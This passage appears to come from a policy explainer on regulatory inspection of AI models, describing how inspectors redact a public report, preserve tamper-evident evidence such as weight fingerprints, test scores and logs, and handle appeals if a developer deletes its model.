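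The public report gives the estimated number of documents and the test scores. The reviewer removes the filter's exact threshold, which is a trade secret, and leaves out the dangerous documents.

### Keeping the evidence

The developer may appeal a year later, by which time it could have deleted the model. The regulator therefore needs evidence that lasts, and most of it takes up very little space. She can keep:

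- the fingerprints of the weights and training files
- the questions, answers and scores
- the dangerous documents from the sample
- the program and the 200 examples used to train the spare copy
- a log of who ran what, and when

The inspectors encrypt this package before they tell the developer what they found. They split the key between the regulator and the court, and publish a fingerprint of the package so that nobody can change it unnoticed. Tlaie and Farrell similarly recommend logs that nobody can alter, because investigators may need to check months or years later what happened during an evaluation.

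The package doesn't contain the weights, so the developer would have to keep the original model until the appeal is over. A court-appointed expert could visit, check that the fingerprint matches, and repeat the tests on the developer's machines. The scores might differ slightly between runs, so the inspectors should run each test several times during the original inspection and record how much the results vary.

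If the developer has deleted the model, the expert can't reproduce the regulator's results. The law could let the court accept those results in that case, or the regulator could ask at the start for an encrypted copy to go to a third party. The first option avoids making another copy, but the second is safer if the developer would rather lose the appeal than let anyone look at the model again.
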